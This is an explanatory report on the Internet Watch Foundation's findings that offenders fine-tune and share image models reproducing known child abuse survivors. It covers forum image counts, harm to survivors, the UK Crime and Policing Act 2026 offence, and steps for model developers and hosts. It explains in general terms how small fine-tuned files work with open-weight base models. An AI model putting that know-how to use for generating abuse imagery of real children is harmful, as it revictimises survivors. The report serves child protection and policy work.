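# Image models fine-tuned on known victims of child sexual abuse: the Internet Watch Foundation's findings

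## What did the Internet Watch Foundation find, and how strong is the evidence?

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds images and videos of child sexual abuse, known as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and works to have them removed from the internet. Since 2023, a small but growing share of the material its analysts see has come from generative AI. The IWF published its first full account of this, *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery*, in October 2023 and an update, *What has changed in the AI CSAM landscape?*, in July 2024.

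Most of the figures in both concern AI CSAM in general, meaning CSAM made or altered with AI. But the analysts also reported that offenders were building and exchanging image models that reproduce one particular child. This is usually either a famous child or a known victim, meaning a real person whose childhood abuse someone recorded and whose images analysts or police already recognise. Offenders can use such a model to make new abuse images of a survivor long after the abuse has ended. There is good evidence that these models exist but much less on how many there are, and the large totals that news stories usually quote do not bear on that question.

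### How the analysts work

The IWF, which is not a police force, has legal permission to view, assess and keep images that most people in the UK would commit a crime by possessing. Technology companies, government, other funders and the public pay for it. Its hotline relies on reports from the public and partner organisations, and on its analysts' own searches. The analysts are allowed to search the open web and the dark web (sites that ordinary browsers and search engines do not reach). The police are responsible for peer-to-peer networks, encrypted chats and most material behind a paywall.

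An analyst assesses each image against two UK statutes. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers any indecent image of a child that appears to be a photograph, however it was made. The statutory term for a made-up image of this kind is "pseudo-photograph". Drawings, cartoons and other non-photographic images can be "prohibited images" under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which has a separate test. Analysts also place each criminal pseudo-photograph in one of three sentencing categories, of which Category A is the most serious.

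Analysts judge separately whether an image came from an AI system, which is arguably harder. According to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026), they look for obvious mistakes in the image and take account of what victims say about it. Visible mistakes have become a poorer guide. The IWF acknowledged in its 2023 report that its analysts might have missed some photorealistic AI images while processing ordinary reports. According to its 2025 data, in the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, the glossy look analysts once relied on no longer distinguishes AI images. Kerry Smith, the charity's chief executive, wrote in her foreword to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) that her staff can often tell an image is synthetic only because they know the child and know that the scene never took place.

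Analysts' recognition of known victims is strong evidence that AI images of those victims circulate, because the analysts have seen the original material for years. However, known victims may be over-represented among the images that analysts label as AI-made, because an AI image of a child whom nobody recognises is more likely to pass as a photograph.

### Why a model of one person can be a small file

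An image model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a developer sets by training on huge numbers of captioned pictures. This training produces a base model that can depict almost any subject. Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a narrower collection so that it becomes good at one style or one face. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is an efficient form of fine-tuning that leaves the base model's parameters unchanged and learns a small set of adjustments to use with them. The resulting file holds only the adjustments, so it is small and easy to share. It works only with the base model, but anyone can download an open-weight base model and run it on their own computer. Here, a victim-specific model means a fine-tuned model made to produce new images of one known victim.

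### Two counts of one forum

The best-known figures in the 2023 report come from a single dark web forum devoted to CSAM. Analysts identified all 20,254 AI-generated images that users posted there in September 2023 and selected the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal. Twelve analysts spent a combined 87.5 hours assessing these, a little under half a minute per image, and found 2,978 to be criminal. For the 2024 update, the IWF collected images posted on the same forum between 9 March and 7 April. Analysts removed duplicates and assessed all 12,148 remaining images, without first selecting those most likely to be criminal.

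| | September 2023 | March–April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI images posted, duplicates included | 20,254 | 13,906 |
| Images assessed | 11,108 (likeliest to be criminal) | 12,148 (all unique images) |
| Criminal pseudo-photographs | 2,562 | 2,985 |
| Criminal prohibited images | 416 | 527 |
| All criminal images | 2,978 | 3,512 |
| Category A, as a share of criminal pseudo-photographs | 22% | 32% |
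| Realistic enough to treat as photographs, as a share of all images assessed | 82% | 90% |

Users posted about a third fewer AI images in the second period, but the number of criminal images rose by 18%. As a share of all images posted, criminal images rose from roughly 15% to 25%, though duplicates make this comparison approximate. Their share of the images assessed barely changed (27%, then 29%), but this comparison is less fair because the 2023 analysts had already set aside clearly lawful images.

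The ten-percentage-point increase in Category A material is better supported, because both percentages are shares of criminal pseudo-photographs. The Internet Watch Foundation attributed it to the tools and their users becoming more capable of producing complex scenes. That is plausible, but the increase could also reflect a change in who was posting. The charity acknowledged that a few people posted large batches in each period, and that this group had partly changed between the two. The forum's users also had particular preferences, so the mix of severity and the predominance of girls (over 99% of the criminal images) may not hold elsewhere.

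The update's best-known figure comes from its executive summary, where the IWF stated that 90% of the images assessed were realistic enough to fall under the same law as real CSAM. This is a share of all 12,148 images assessed, including lawful ones, so it does not mean that 90% were illegal or that 90% of the illegal images were realistic. In the detailed results, subtracting the 527 prohibited images and the 651 lawful images that analysts classed as non-photographic leaves 10,970, which is 90% of the total. Some of those 10,970 showed adults or were unrelated to the IWF's remit. Only 2,985 were criminal pseudo-photographs, about a quarter of the images assessed.

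The same calculation gives the 82% for 2023, but that percentage describes the preselected subset, so the apparent rise of eight points may be partly due to the change in method. Among criminal images alone, the share of pseudo-photographs did not rise; it was 86% in 2023 and 85% in 2024. Most of the criminal material on this forum already looked photographic in the first count, and the second count found a larger number of such images and a more severe mix.

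None of this shows how many images depicted known victims. In 2023 the IWF reported "an increasing number" of AI images featuring known victims and famous children, without separating the two groups or giving a count of either. The closest thing to a measurement is an analysis of the technical data attached to the 2024 images. Useful data survived in 1,675 of the 12,148 images (14%). From these data the IWF identified many LoRA files that appeared to be for generating named children. It cautioned that the 1,675 images probably came from a few sets by a few people. The result therefore cannot be generalized to the whole forum or beyond it.

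### "Olivia" and the 128 models

The Internet Watch Foundation's 2023 report had already made the general claim that offenders who fine-tuned models on CSAM often used images of one child, usually a known victim or a celebrity. Analysts had long known that some offenders collect images of a preferred victim, and offenders were now requesting models of particular children as well as images. In just over 100 posts on one forum, users claimed to be sharing models fine-tuned on CSAM of some kind. The charity did not estimate the number of models from these posts. It said that a definite count was impossible and that it had no remit to test the models even if someone downloaded them all.

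The 2024 update reported that analysts had found an anonymous web page with links to fine-tuned models for 128 named victims of child sexual abuse. The person who shared the page seemed to be active mostly in peer-to-peer networks, which the IWF cannot investigate. Each entry offered several variations. One entry was for a survivor the IWF calls "Olivia". The IWF had described her case in its 2018 annual report, when analysts were still seeing images of her every day, five years after her rescue. The update described the model of her as free to download within a couple of clicks. When a user elsewhere asked whether anyone had made a model of her, others directed that user to the same page. The models themselves were legal in the UK at the time.

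The figure of 128 victims comes from one page that IWF analysts saw at one moment. The IWF described the page's links, names and options, but did not describe downloading the files, running them or comparing their output with images of the victims. Its analysts probably did none of this, since the IWF had said the year before that it had no remit to test models. The safest reading is therefore that one person had assembled links and presented them as models of 128 victims. The published account does not establish whether every link worked, whether every file produced a recognisable likeness, or how many people downloaded any of them. The figure is also not an estimate of the number of survivors affected. The true number could be higher, as the IWF suspected, because so much of this exchange takes place in networks it cannot enter.

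The evidence is stronger for Olivia's case than for the other 127. The IWF identified the survivor from its own long experience of her images, described the model as available, and recorded separate demand for it. It also stated in the update that models like this one had been trained on the abuse imagery analysts were seeing in 2018. This is probably right, but the IWF did not explain how it established this, and the description of the page alone would not prove it.

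Outside confirmation is harder to find for the figure of 128 than for the practice. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, repeats the figure, but it is only passing on the IWF's finding. The police have supported the wider warning. In the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Worst nightmares’ come true* (2023), the press release for the first report, Ian Critchley, who led on child protection for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said that AI was no longer an emerging threat and was already affecting the officers who work to identify victims. He spoke of offenders making images to their own specifications. He did not mention models of known victims, and he spoke nine months before the update appeared, so his statement cannot confirm the figure.

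Later observations by the IWF show that the page was not an isolated find. In December 2025 its analysts examined a dark web forum that offered 202 individual models, the IWF reported the following March. Some reproduced identified victims, while others reproduced child actors, influencers or young athletes, or were not based on a particular child. The difference between 202 and 128 is not evidence of growth, because the larger number covers several kinds of model and the smaller covers only one. During 2025 analysts also found subscription sites that let customers choose among models of children, some of them "clearly based on the likenesses" of known victims. The IWF has therefore seen such models through a page of free links, a forum and several commercial sites over about two years. Its analysts are well placed to recognise the children, but all of these observations come from a single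 organisation.

### The figures for 2025 and 2026

The annual totals come from the IWF's routine work of handling reports and searching, so they do not form a single trend with the two forum counts. In 2025, analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic CSAM. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reported a 14% increase from 2024.

That modest increase combines a sharp rise in videos with a fall in still images. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives 3,443 videos for 2025 against 13 for 2024, and a combined total of 15,036 images and videos for the two years. By subtraction, still images fell by about a third, from just under 7,000 in 2024 to 4,586 in 2025, even though 2025 set a record overall. This calculation assumes that the IWF used the same definitions throughout. Analysts believe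 that some producers moved from stills to video as open video models became available, though the IWF notes that it does not record this.

The number of stills rose again in the first half of 2026. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as CSAM in those six months, up 40% from 4,512 in the whole of 2025. The 2025 figure is slightly below the 4,586 in the IWF's own annual data, but the gap is too small to affect the trend. Both of Pandey's figures cover only still images, so the 6,310 should not be compared with the 8,029 for 2025, which includes video. The six-month count came within about a tenth of the count for all of 2024.

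These figures cover only the material that one hotline came across, so they cannot measure global prevalence. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) warns that its video total depends partly on where analysts choose to search and on what the public reports, and the same must be true of its total for still images. The totals would rise if analysts spent more hours on AI material, even if the amount in circulation stayed the same, and they would fall if AI images became more realistic and analysts mistook more of them for photographs. AI-generated images made up 1% of the 449,298 images that the IWF recorded as child sexual abuse in 2025. The IWF also notes that one child may appear many times in its data and that some producers make large sets depicting the same child, so the totals do not show how many children were depicted.

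## How do these models harm people whose abuse has ended?

In 2013, police rescued a survivor whom the IWF calls Olivia. She had suffered sexual abuse as a young child, and images of it had spread widely online. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *The horror and the heartbreak* (2024), by July 2024 she was entering her twenties, people were still sharing the images, and a model for making new ones was free to download.

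The article does not quote Olivia or say whether she knows about the model. It bases its description of how survivors feel on the charity's conversations with other adults. Only some of the harm depends on her knowing. A survivor has to know about a model to dread it, but even if she doesn't, a stranger might recognise her from its output, and police might lose time investigating a picture of something that never happened.

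Child protection organisations use "revictimisation" for the fresh harm a survivor suffers when other people view or share images of them, or make new ones. Most research on it predates image models and concerns the original recordings.

### Losing control of the images

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that runs Canada's tipline for online child exploitation, conducted its online *Survivors' Survey* (2017) with 150 adults whose childhood abuse had been recorded. They could answer mostly in their own words. Of the 78 who explained how the images affected them differently from the abuse itself, 67% pointed to the images' permanence or endless distribution and 35% to their own powerlessness. Eight respondents said that the abuse had affected them more or that they saw no difference.

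The sample was not representative. Nearly half the respondents had lived in the Netherlands when they were abused, largely because a big victims' network there could spread the word. The charity also acknowledged that people already in touch with support services were probably more likely to hear of the survey. *The complex experience of child pornography survivors* (Gewirtz-Meydan, Walsh and colleagues, 2018) had a similar limitation because it used a convenience sample of 133 adult survivors. Nearly half of them felt that the making of the images had caused problems different from those caused by the rest of the abuse.

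Interviews with younger people support this. *The psychological impact on and mental health outcomes for victim-survivors* (Forrester Fellowes, Kloess and Gladden, 2026) reviews 18 peer-reviewed studies of child sexual abuse with an online element. The permanence of images came up in all nine studies that included qualitative data. "You can delete it, but it's never fully deleted," one participant said. Fourteen of the 18 studies had only children as participants, so the review is better evidence of how permanence feels to young people than of its effects over decades.

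Survivors of recorded abuse already had no say over who saw the images. A model fine-tuned on a victim also lets a stranger decide what the images show, including things that never happened, such as the victim appearing to be a willing participant. A survivor called Megan told the Guardian in 2024 that altered images could give a "false impression" that the abuse had not harmed her, or that she had enjoyed it. She was describing something she feared could happen, and the Internet Watch Foundation, which quotes her in its 2026 report, does not suggest that anyone had made a model of her. Survivors have long had similar fears. Nearly half of those surveyed by Gewirtz-Meydan and colleagues worried all the time that people would recognise them or think they had been willing participants.

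### Fear of recognition

In the 2017 survey, 69% of the 103 people who answered the question said they worried that someone who had seen the images would recognise them. Thirty of 99 respondents said they had already been recognised this way. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection described the worry as constant, although the question as printed asked only whether respondents worried.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Experiences of child sexual abuse material survivors* draws on a later survey of 281 survivors, with similar results. Of the 135 who answered the question, 100 feared being recognised. Someone had recognised 82 of the survivors from the images, and 78 of them later suffered further harassment or abuse, online or in person. These figures show that the fear is reasonable, but the proportions should not be applied to survivors in general, because those who had been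 through this may have been more willing to take part.

The Internet Watch Foundation reported in 2026, citing the Canadian survey, that 87% of survivors had experienced additional harm such as stalking or blackmail. This figure is widely repeated, but in the survey it represents 13 of the 15 people who described how being identified had affected them, and the stalking and blackmail come from answers to a different question. The later survey's 78 out of 82 is stronger evidence for much the same point.

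AI images probably add to the risk, because they show a survivor's face to more people and give offenders a reason to keep looking at it. This is an inference, since the 2017 survey came before the technology and the later survey's published findings do not separate AI images from original recordings.

### New images without limit

Once police have rescued a child, the abuser can no longer record new abuse. Other people can keep copying the existing images, but those are limited in number. With a model fine-tuned on images of that child, people can keep making new ones. One analyst told the Internet Watch Foundation that some AI images of a known victim were "even more severe than the images that were actually taken in reality".

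The Marie Collins Foundation, a UK charity that supports victims of technology-assisted child sexual abuse, regards AI images of survivors as a continuation of the same harm. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse a 'stark vision of the future'* (2024) quotes the charity's chief executive, Victoria Green, as saying that survivors are revictimised every time someone views the images and that this is "no different with AI images". She added that knowing offenders can easily make more causes survivors "immense anxiety". Her account is informed by the charity's work with survivors, but it is not a measurement of the harm.

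Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, considered it almost certain that the known effects of circulating abuse images, including post-traumatic symptoms, shame and self-blame, would persist when offenders use AI to multiply or alter the images. They also suggested that wholly new synthetic abuse material might distort survivors' memories of what happened. But they wrote that it was not yet clear whether AI CSAM would produce a distinct pattern of trauma.

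None of these studies measured the effect of a victim-specific model separately from the effect of the original images circulating. Forrester Fellowes and colleagues searched the literature in June 2024, a month before the IWF published its account of the model of Olivia. A direct test would have to compare survivors who know that such a model of them exists with survivors who know only that the original images are circulating. This would be hard to do ethically, because a survivor might first learn of the model from a researcher's question.

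The closest evidence concerns sexualised deepfakes, which are fabricated or altered sexual images of real people, often made with AI. In *There is nothing fake about the harm*, Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) studied the experiences of people subjected to them and noted that little research had examined whether the harms were distinct. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a survey by Thorn, a US child protection organisation, in which 84% of teenagers and young adults recognised that deepfake nudes harm the people they depict. That figure mostly reflects opinion, but victims in the same research reported humiliation, anxiety and loss of control. Unlike many people depicted in deepfakes, survivors of recorded abuse already have sexual images of them in circulation, so their reactions could well be worse and may also differ in kind.

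### Removal and support

Removal services rely heavily on recognising images that someone has already assessed. The Canadian Centre's Project Arachnid, for example, looks for known CSAM on the open and dark web and sends removal notices to the companies involved. Such services typically compare each image's digital fingerprint, called a hash, with a list of hashes of known material. A newly generated image is not on the list, so someone has to find and assess it first. Even if a hotline removed every image a model had produced, offenders would still have the model on their computers.

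The Internet Watch Foundation recorded 491 reports containing realistic AI-generated CSAM in 2025, up from 193 in 2024, but its 2026 report still described AI CSAM as a relatively small share of the illegal content it acts on. The burden on each survivor is heavier than that share suggests, because a single small model file can produce new images of that person indefinitely.

Survivors do some of the work of getting images removed. Of the 169 who told the Canadian Centre for Child Protection whether they had asked online services to remove images, 100 had not. Some did not know how to, some could not face looking at the images, and some expected no cooperation. Many of those who did ask met delay, silence or refusal. The Centre's *New report shares survivor experiences with tech companies' failures* quotes a survivor who described having to spend more than two hours a day "looking for our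 own abuse" so that companies would take it down. The survivor was talking about removal in general, but anyone who tried to remove a model's images this way would never finish, because the model can keep producing new ones.

Even the protective use of abuse images can hurt survivors. In a collective statement reported by Medianet (2025), survivors who took part in an Australian research project, many of whom appear in CSAM, said that the lawful or institutional use of the material "can feel like a continuation of the original harm". Hotlines and police need to keep some record of known images to find copies, so no removal system fully avoids this objection.

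The help available depends partly on age. Report Remove, which the IWF runs with the helpline Childline, lets under-18s in the UK report sexual images of themselves, including AI-generated ones. Olivia is too old to use it. An adult can still report images to the IWF anonymously. The Finnish organisation Protect Children has also launched the ECHO Survivor Hub, with the IWF and a policing research institute, to guide and support survivors of CSAM.

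### A new victim, a known victim or nobody real

When police find an unfamiliar image of abuse, their most urgent task is to work out whether it shows a child who needs rescuing. It might show a new victim, a known victim who is already safe, or no real child. Realistic AI images make these cases harder to tell apart, and even analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation sometimes rely on already knowing the victim to do so.

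Investigators who recognise a victim such as Olivia in an unfamiliar image may still not know whether the image is real. It could be the output of a model, or an original recording they have never seen, with clues to another offender or another child. They may miss those clues if they assume the image is synthetic, or spend days investigating a scene that never took place if they assume it is real.

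The wider risk is to children nobody has yet identified. Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that checking whether an image is real delays the response to children who are being abused now. They add that AI editing can erase the details investigators use to identify and locate a child. Technology companies do not always say whether an image is AI-generated when they report it to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material. That may be sensible caution, since a wrong label could lead police to overlook a child in danger, but it leaves police with more sorting to do.

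Alex Murray of the National Crime Agency, which leads the UK's work against serious and organised crime, gave a similar warning in the Internet Watch Foundation's *Professionals working with children given 'vital guidance'* (2025). He expected AI tools to increase the volume of material and make it harder to identify and safeguard victims. These are credible judgements from people close to the work, but none includes a figure for the hours lost or the number of children police reached too late.

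Offenders may also exploit the confusion in court by claiming that genuine evidence of abuse came from AI. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) describes this as a "deepfake defence". Such arguments are still uncommon in these cases. But if a model of a survivor exists, the claim could sound more plausible, and she might have to hear a lawyer deny that a recording of her abuse is real.

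### The claim that no real child is harmed

Some people argue that synthetic images are harmless, or at least less harmful, because making them involves no abuse. Ó Ciardha and colleagues trace a careful version of this argument to the philosophers Moen and Sterri, who wrote in 2018, before the current image models existed. Moen and Sterri argued that material involving no real child may not be inherently harmful, and that access to it might prevent some offences by giving people an alternative.

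Whatever its merits for fictional characters, the first part of this argument does not apply to a victim-specific model, because the person depicted is real and offenders use the record of her abuse to make the model. The harms that survivors describe come from other people's use of their images and likeness, and from what those people may then do. These harms do not depend on whether the particular scene happened. This reply also holds regardless of how the images affect the people who view them.

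A model can harm a survivor who doesn't know it exists, because a stranger could still recognise her from its images. Its maker also cannot guarantee that she will never find out. There is a strong case that using someone's childhood abuse in this way wrongs them even if they never hear of it. Even if the images prevented other offences, a survivor who had agreed to none of this would bear the harm.

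There is a separate dispute about whether viewing wholly fictitious images makes people more or less likely to abuse children, and the evidence is weak in both directions. Some population studies have linked wider access to pornography, including CSAM, with lower rates of sexual offending, but Ó Ciardha and colleagues point out that such natural experiments are hard to interpret. The Internet Watch Foundation cites a 2021 survey by Protect Children in which 37% of 5,171 respondents said they had sought direct contact with children after viewing CSAM. That survey concerns CSAM in general and cannot show that viewing it led respondents to seek contact.

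Ó Ciardha and colleagues think the risks of AI CSAM substantially outweigh any speculative benefit. They leave room for research into whether some carefully controlled synthetic material could help certain people avoid offending, provided the material cannot depict real children and is not built from representations of them. Victim-specific models meet neither condition.

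## Is it illegal in the UK to make, possess or share such a model?

AI-generated abuse images of a survivor are illegal in the UK, but the Home Office and the IWF both concluded that a model for making them was not. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, created an offence to close that gap. The offence had not taken effect by late August, and its status since then is unclear.

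### What was already a crime

IWF analysts assess images under the Protection of Children Act 1978 and the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which also apply to people who make or keep those images. The Youth Justice Legal Centre's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) advises lawyers who represent children to check that prosecutors have correctly distinguished pseudo-photographs from prohibited images.

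Someone who fine-tunes a model on recordings of a survivor's abuse must have those recordings, and possessing them is itself a crime. But that charge doesn't cover the model. A person who downloads the finished model may never have had the recordings, and police may find a model without finding the images its maker used.

### Why the model seemed to fall outside these laws

The IWF said in 2024 that the models of 128 named victims were legal. Nearly two years later, the Home Office's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) cited the same page of models and described fine-tuned models as "not currently illegal". The factsheet came out in May, after the Act had passed but before the new offence had come into force.

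The reasoning follows from the older statutes, which deal with images. A fine-tuned model is not an image, and no new abuse image exists until someone runs it.

However, a prosecutor could argue that the 1978 Act covers a victim-specific model. The Act also applies to stored data that is "capable of conversion" into an indecent pseudo-photograph, which is how it covers ordinary image files, and a computer can use the model to produce indecent images. But an image file encodes one particular picture, whereas a model produces a new picture only when someone combines it with a base model and further input. The Home Office's reading is probably right. Even if it is wrong, a specific offence would spare prosecutors from having to win this argument in court.

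### What the new offence covers

Section 72 of the Act adds the offence to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 for England and Wales. A person commits it by making or adapting a thing "for use for creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing, which the Act calls a CSA image-generator. The images covered are indecent photographs, pseudo-photographs and most prohibited images.

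A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form. This wording covers LoRA files, which facilitate the creation of an image even though they cannot produce one on their own. It also covers a subscription site built to generate abuse images, even if customers never receive a copy of the model.

The offence under section 72 depends on what the model is for. A model made to produce abuse images of a known victim is illegal even if its maker used only ordinary photographs of her. Abuse images that end up in a developer's training data by accident do not make the resulting model a CSA image-generator. According to the Youth Justice Legal Centre, the IWF had recommended a ban on training AI on CSAM, which would have made the offence depend on the training data instead. Section 72 does not require proof that anyone has used the model to make an image.

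The maximum sentence is five years in prison, a fine or both. In England and Wales, an offender sentenced to at least 12 months also comes under the part of the 2003 Act that contains the sex offender notification rules.

The Act also extends the offence of possessing a "paedophile manual", an item that contains advice or guidance about sexually abusing children. According to the Home Office, the offence had excluded guidance on making pseudo-photographs and prohibited images, and the amendment adds both.

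### Someone who adapts a model to a known victim

The offence most clearly covers a person who fine-tunes a model to produce abuse images of a survivor such as Olivia, because that person has adapted the model for the prohibited purpose. They commit the offence even if they never share the model. The Act allows some defendants to argue that they did not know what they had, but not those charged with making or adapting a model.

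The prosecution would still have to prove what the model was for. This could be difficult if the model only reproduces a person's face, because such a model can have innocent uses. The training images and the maker's description of the model would probably be important evidence. If the training images were abuse images, prosecutors could also bring charges over those.

Anyone, including a person who made the model, has a defence if they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world. The intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator, have similar defences when carrying out specified functions. The crime-prevention defence is not confined to police officers, so IWF analysts who had to handle a model in their work could probably rely on it. There is no general defence for research, although the Act separately lets ministers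 authorise testing.

### Someone who knowingly possesses or shares one

Possessing the model is an offence even if the person never runs it. The Act provides two further defences to possession, which the defendant has to prove. The first applies if someone sent them the model without any request and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The second applies if they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. A person who asked for a model of a known victim, knowing what it was, cannot use either defence.

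The section makes no exception for models that people already have. The regulations that bring the offence into force can include transitional arrangements, but unless these provide otherwise, someone who downloaded a model while it was legal would commit the offence by keeping it after the law takes effect.

There is no exception for defendants under 18 either. Before the new offence existed, the Youth Justice Legal Centre warned that children may use these tools without understanding the legal consequences, and favoured dealing with them outside court where possible. It was writing about images, but its concern applies to models too. The Act also denies defendants a defence that the Modern Slavery Act 2015 gives to some victims of trafficking and slavery who commit crimes. This could matter if an exploiter forces a child to keep or pass on a model.

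Sharing a model, whether free or for money, counts as supplying it. It is less clear whether the person who compiled the page of models that the IWF found in 2024 committed this offence, because the page consisted of links. If that person also controlled the files, it would be straightforward to charge them with supplying the models or offering to supply them. If other people held the files, prosecutors would have to show that posting the links amounted to an offer to supply.

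A separate offence in the Act may fit that situation better. The Home Office describes it as carrying out internet activity with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse, and gives maintaining or providing access to a site as examples.

### A host that does not know what it is storing

The Act gives hosts their own protection. It defines "internet service provider" to include any provider of a service available over the internet, so the term covers a platform that stores models for its users as well as a company that sells broadband.

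Such a host does not commit the offence by storing a user's CSA image-generator if it did not know what the file was when the user uploaded it. Once it knows, it must promptly remove the file or disable access to it. The Act does not define "promptly". The protection does not apply if the user was acting under the host's authority or control, for example if a company directed someone to upload the model.

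The protection for stored files depends on what the host actually knows, whereas the general defence for possessors and suppliers fails if they had cause to suspect. A host with grounds for suspicion but no actual knowledge could therefore fail to establish the general defence and still be protected. This is reasonable for a platform that holds far more files than its staff could examine, but it means the offence gives hosts little reason to look for these models. Any duty to search for them would have to come from other law, such as the Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces.

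It may also be unclear when a host knows what it is hosting. Unlike most abuse images, a model file can't be recognised on sight. A complaint based only on the file's name and description might raise a strong suspicion without proving what the model was made for. The Act does not specify how much evidence amounts to knowledge, but a cautious host would remove the file anyway.

The law also protects companies that only carry internet traffic or keep temporary copies to speed it up. None of these protections covers a company that runs its own service for generating abuse images, because the company does more than store a user's file and the service itself can be a CSA image-generator.

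### The developer of a general-purpose base model

Offenders need a base model, and its developer may know that some people will misuse it. The Home Office has assured developers that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models specifically to make them better at creating CSAM.

The test is whether someone made or adapted the thing "for use" in creating abuse images. The definition of the offence does not include the words "specifically" or "optimise", but "for use" most naturally refers to purpose. Parliament did not write "capable of being used", which would have covered many ordinary image models. On this reading, a general-purpose model is not a CSA image-generator, so a developer who releases one does not commit the offence, even if offenders later fine-tune it into a version that is.

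The assurance is still broader than the Act's wording. A court would apply the Act, and a factsheet cannot exempt a whole profession from it. A developer who built a model to produce abuse images would plainly commit the offence. The Act also does not require this to be the model's only or main purpose, so a model with other uses could still be covered.

The difficult cases lie between these two. Suppose a company makes a model for adult sexual images, learns that many customers use it to create images of children, and keeps selling it unchanged. The company would have a good argument that section 72 does not apply, because knowing about misuse is different from making a model for that purpose. Its position would be much weaker if it modified the model to suit those customers or advertised it to them. The Act does not specify whose purpose counts or how a court should treat mixed purposes,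 so judges may have to settle both questions.

### Companies, their officers and conduct abroad

Companies as well as individuals can commit the offence. If a company does so with the consent or connivance of a director, manager or similar officer, that person is also guilty. A director who knowingly agreed to keep a victim-specific model available could therefore face prosecution personally. Carelessness alone would not amount to consent or connivance. Similar rules apply to partnerships and other associations.

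The offence also covers some conduct outside the UK. A UK national can commit it by doing something abroad that would be an offence in England and Wales, and the Act applies the same rule to companies and associations formed under UK law. A British company therefore cannot avoid the offence by supplying a model from overseas. The rule does not cover foreign companies, so prosecutors would need another basis for jurisdiction over an overseas platform with no UK company behind it.

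### Scotland and Northern Ireland

Sections 73 and 74 of the Act create almost the same offence in Northern Ireland and Scotland, with the same five-year maximum sentence. The main difference is that in Scotland a CSA image means only an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph, while in England and Wales and in Northern Ireland it also includes most prohibited images.

A model designed only to produce drawings of abuse could therefore be illegal in England and Northern Ireland but not covered by the Scottish offence. This should matter less for models of known victims, since those that produce realistic images meet the definition throughout the UK. The Home Office factsheet states that the offence applies across the UK and gives the wider definition without mentioning that Scotland's is narrower.

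### Whether the offence is in force

Section 72 did not take effect when the Act became law. Under section 255, the Secretary of State sets its start date by regulations. The Scottish Ministers decide when section 74 starts in Scotland, and Northern Ireland's Department of Justice decides when section 73 starts there. The three offences could therefore begin on different dates.

Only "certain provisions" of the Act came into force on 29 June 2026, according to the Home Office's *Circular 004/2026* (2026). Section 255 lists provisions that start automatically two months after the Act became law, and sections 72 to 74 are not among them. Some accounts wrongly give 29 June as the starting date for the whole Act. The Chartered Society of Forensic Sciences' notice *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, for example, says the Act "comes into effect from 29 June 2026".

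The law firm DWF also explained in a July briefing for police forces, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), that the first commencement regulations had brought only part of the Act into force. It included sexual offending among the reforms still to come, but did not mention CSA image-generators by name.

The official legislation website still marked sections 72 to 74 as prospective, meaning not yet in force, on 25 August 2026. Three more sets of UK commencement regulations appeared on 27 August, 4 September and 16 October. Their official summaries refer only to "a provision" or "specified provisions", so it is unclear whether the section 72 offence had come into force in England and Wales by December. The authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland decide separately when it starts there, and the position in both after August is also unclear.

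In October the Home Office published police guidance, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on a similar-sounding offence. It covers tools that create fake intimate images, often called nudification tools. This offence and the one covering CSA image-generators are in different sections of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, so the guidance does not show that the latter is in force.

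Prosecutors cannot use the new offence against someone for making or sharing a model before the offence took effect, although they can still bring charges over any illegal images. The Home Office factsheet cites no prosecution over a model itself, but the department considered the models legal when it published the factsheet.

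## What can developers and hosts of open-weight models do?

The UK offence largely does not cover developers of general-purpose models, and hosts have to act only once they know what a file is. Companies can do a good deal before the law requires them to act, when they collect training data, test a model, decide whether to publish it, host other people's models or link to them. Some measures make a victim-specific model harder to create, while others only make it harder to find.

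### Why open weights make control harder

A company that runs an image model on its own servers can refuse a request, keep a record of it and close the user's account. If it discovers a weakness, it can fix the model for everyone at once. A company that publishes the model's weights can't do any of this with copies that people run elsewhere. It can take down the download page, but it can't recall those copies, see what people do with them or replace them with a safer version.

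*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), a progress report for the child protection organisation Thorn, describes a company that offers image software both as a hosted service and as an open-source download. The company says it blocks known abuse models in both. It counted no attempts to upload one to the hosted service, but it has no count for the downloaded version because it receives no usage data from that version. A separate platform, which hosts models made by other people, lets customers use certain models only on its own servers, where its filters work.

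The safety of a hosted model depends on the company that runs the service. The subscription sites that the IWF found in 2025 were also hosted services, and they sold access to AI models of children.

The progress report follows up on voluntary commitments that Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a non-profit that promotes responsible technology, launched in April 2024. It covers eleven companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. One commitment is to remove models built to produce AI CSAM from platforms and search results, including models that target specific children. The companies supplied the information and Thorn did not audit it, so the report is weak evidence of how much abuse the commitments have prevented.

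### Screening the training data

Developers can remove CSAM from the images they use to train a base model. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, ran the best-known test of how well this works when it audited a public dataset of more than five billion image links. LAION, a German non-profit, had compiled the dataset from the open web, and several developers had trained image models on it.

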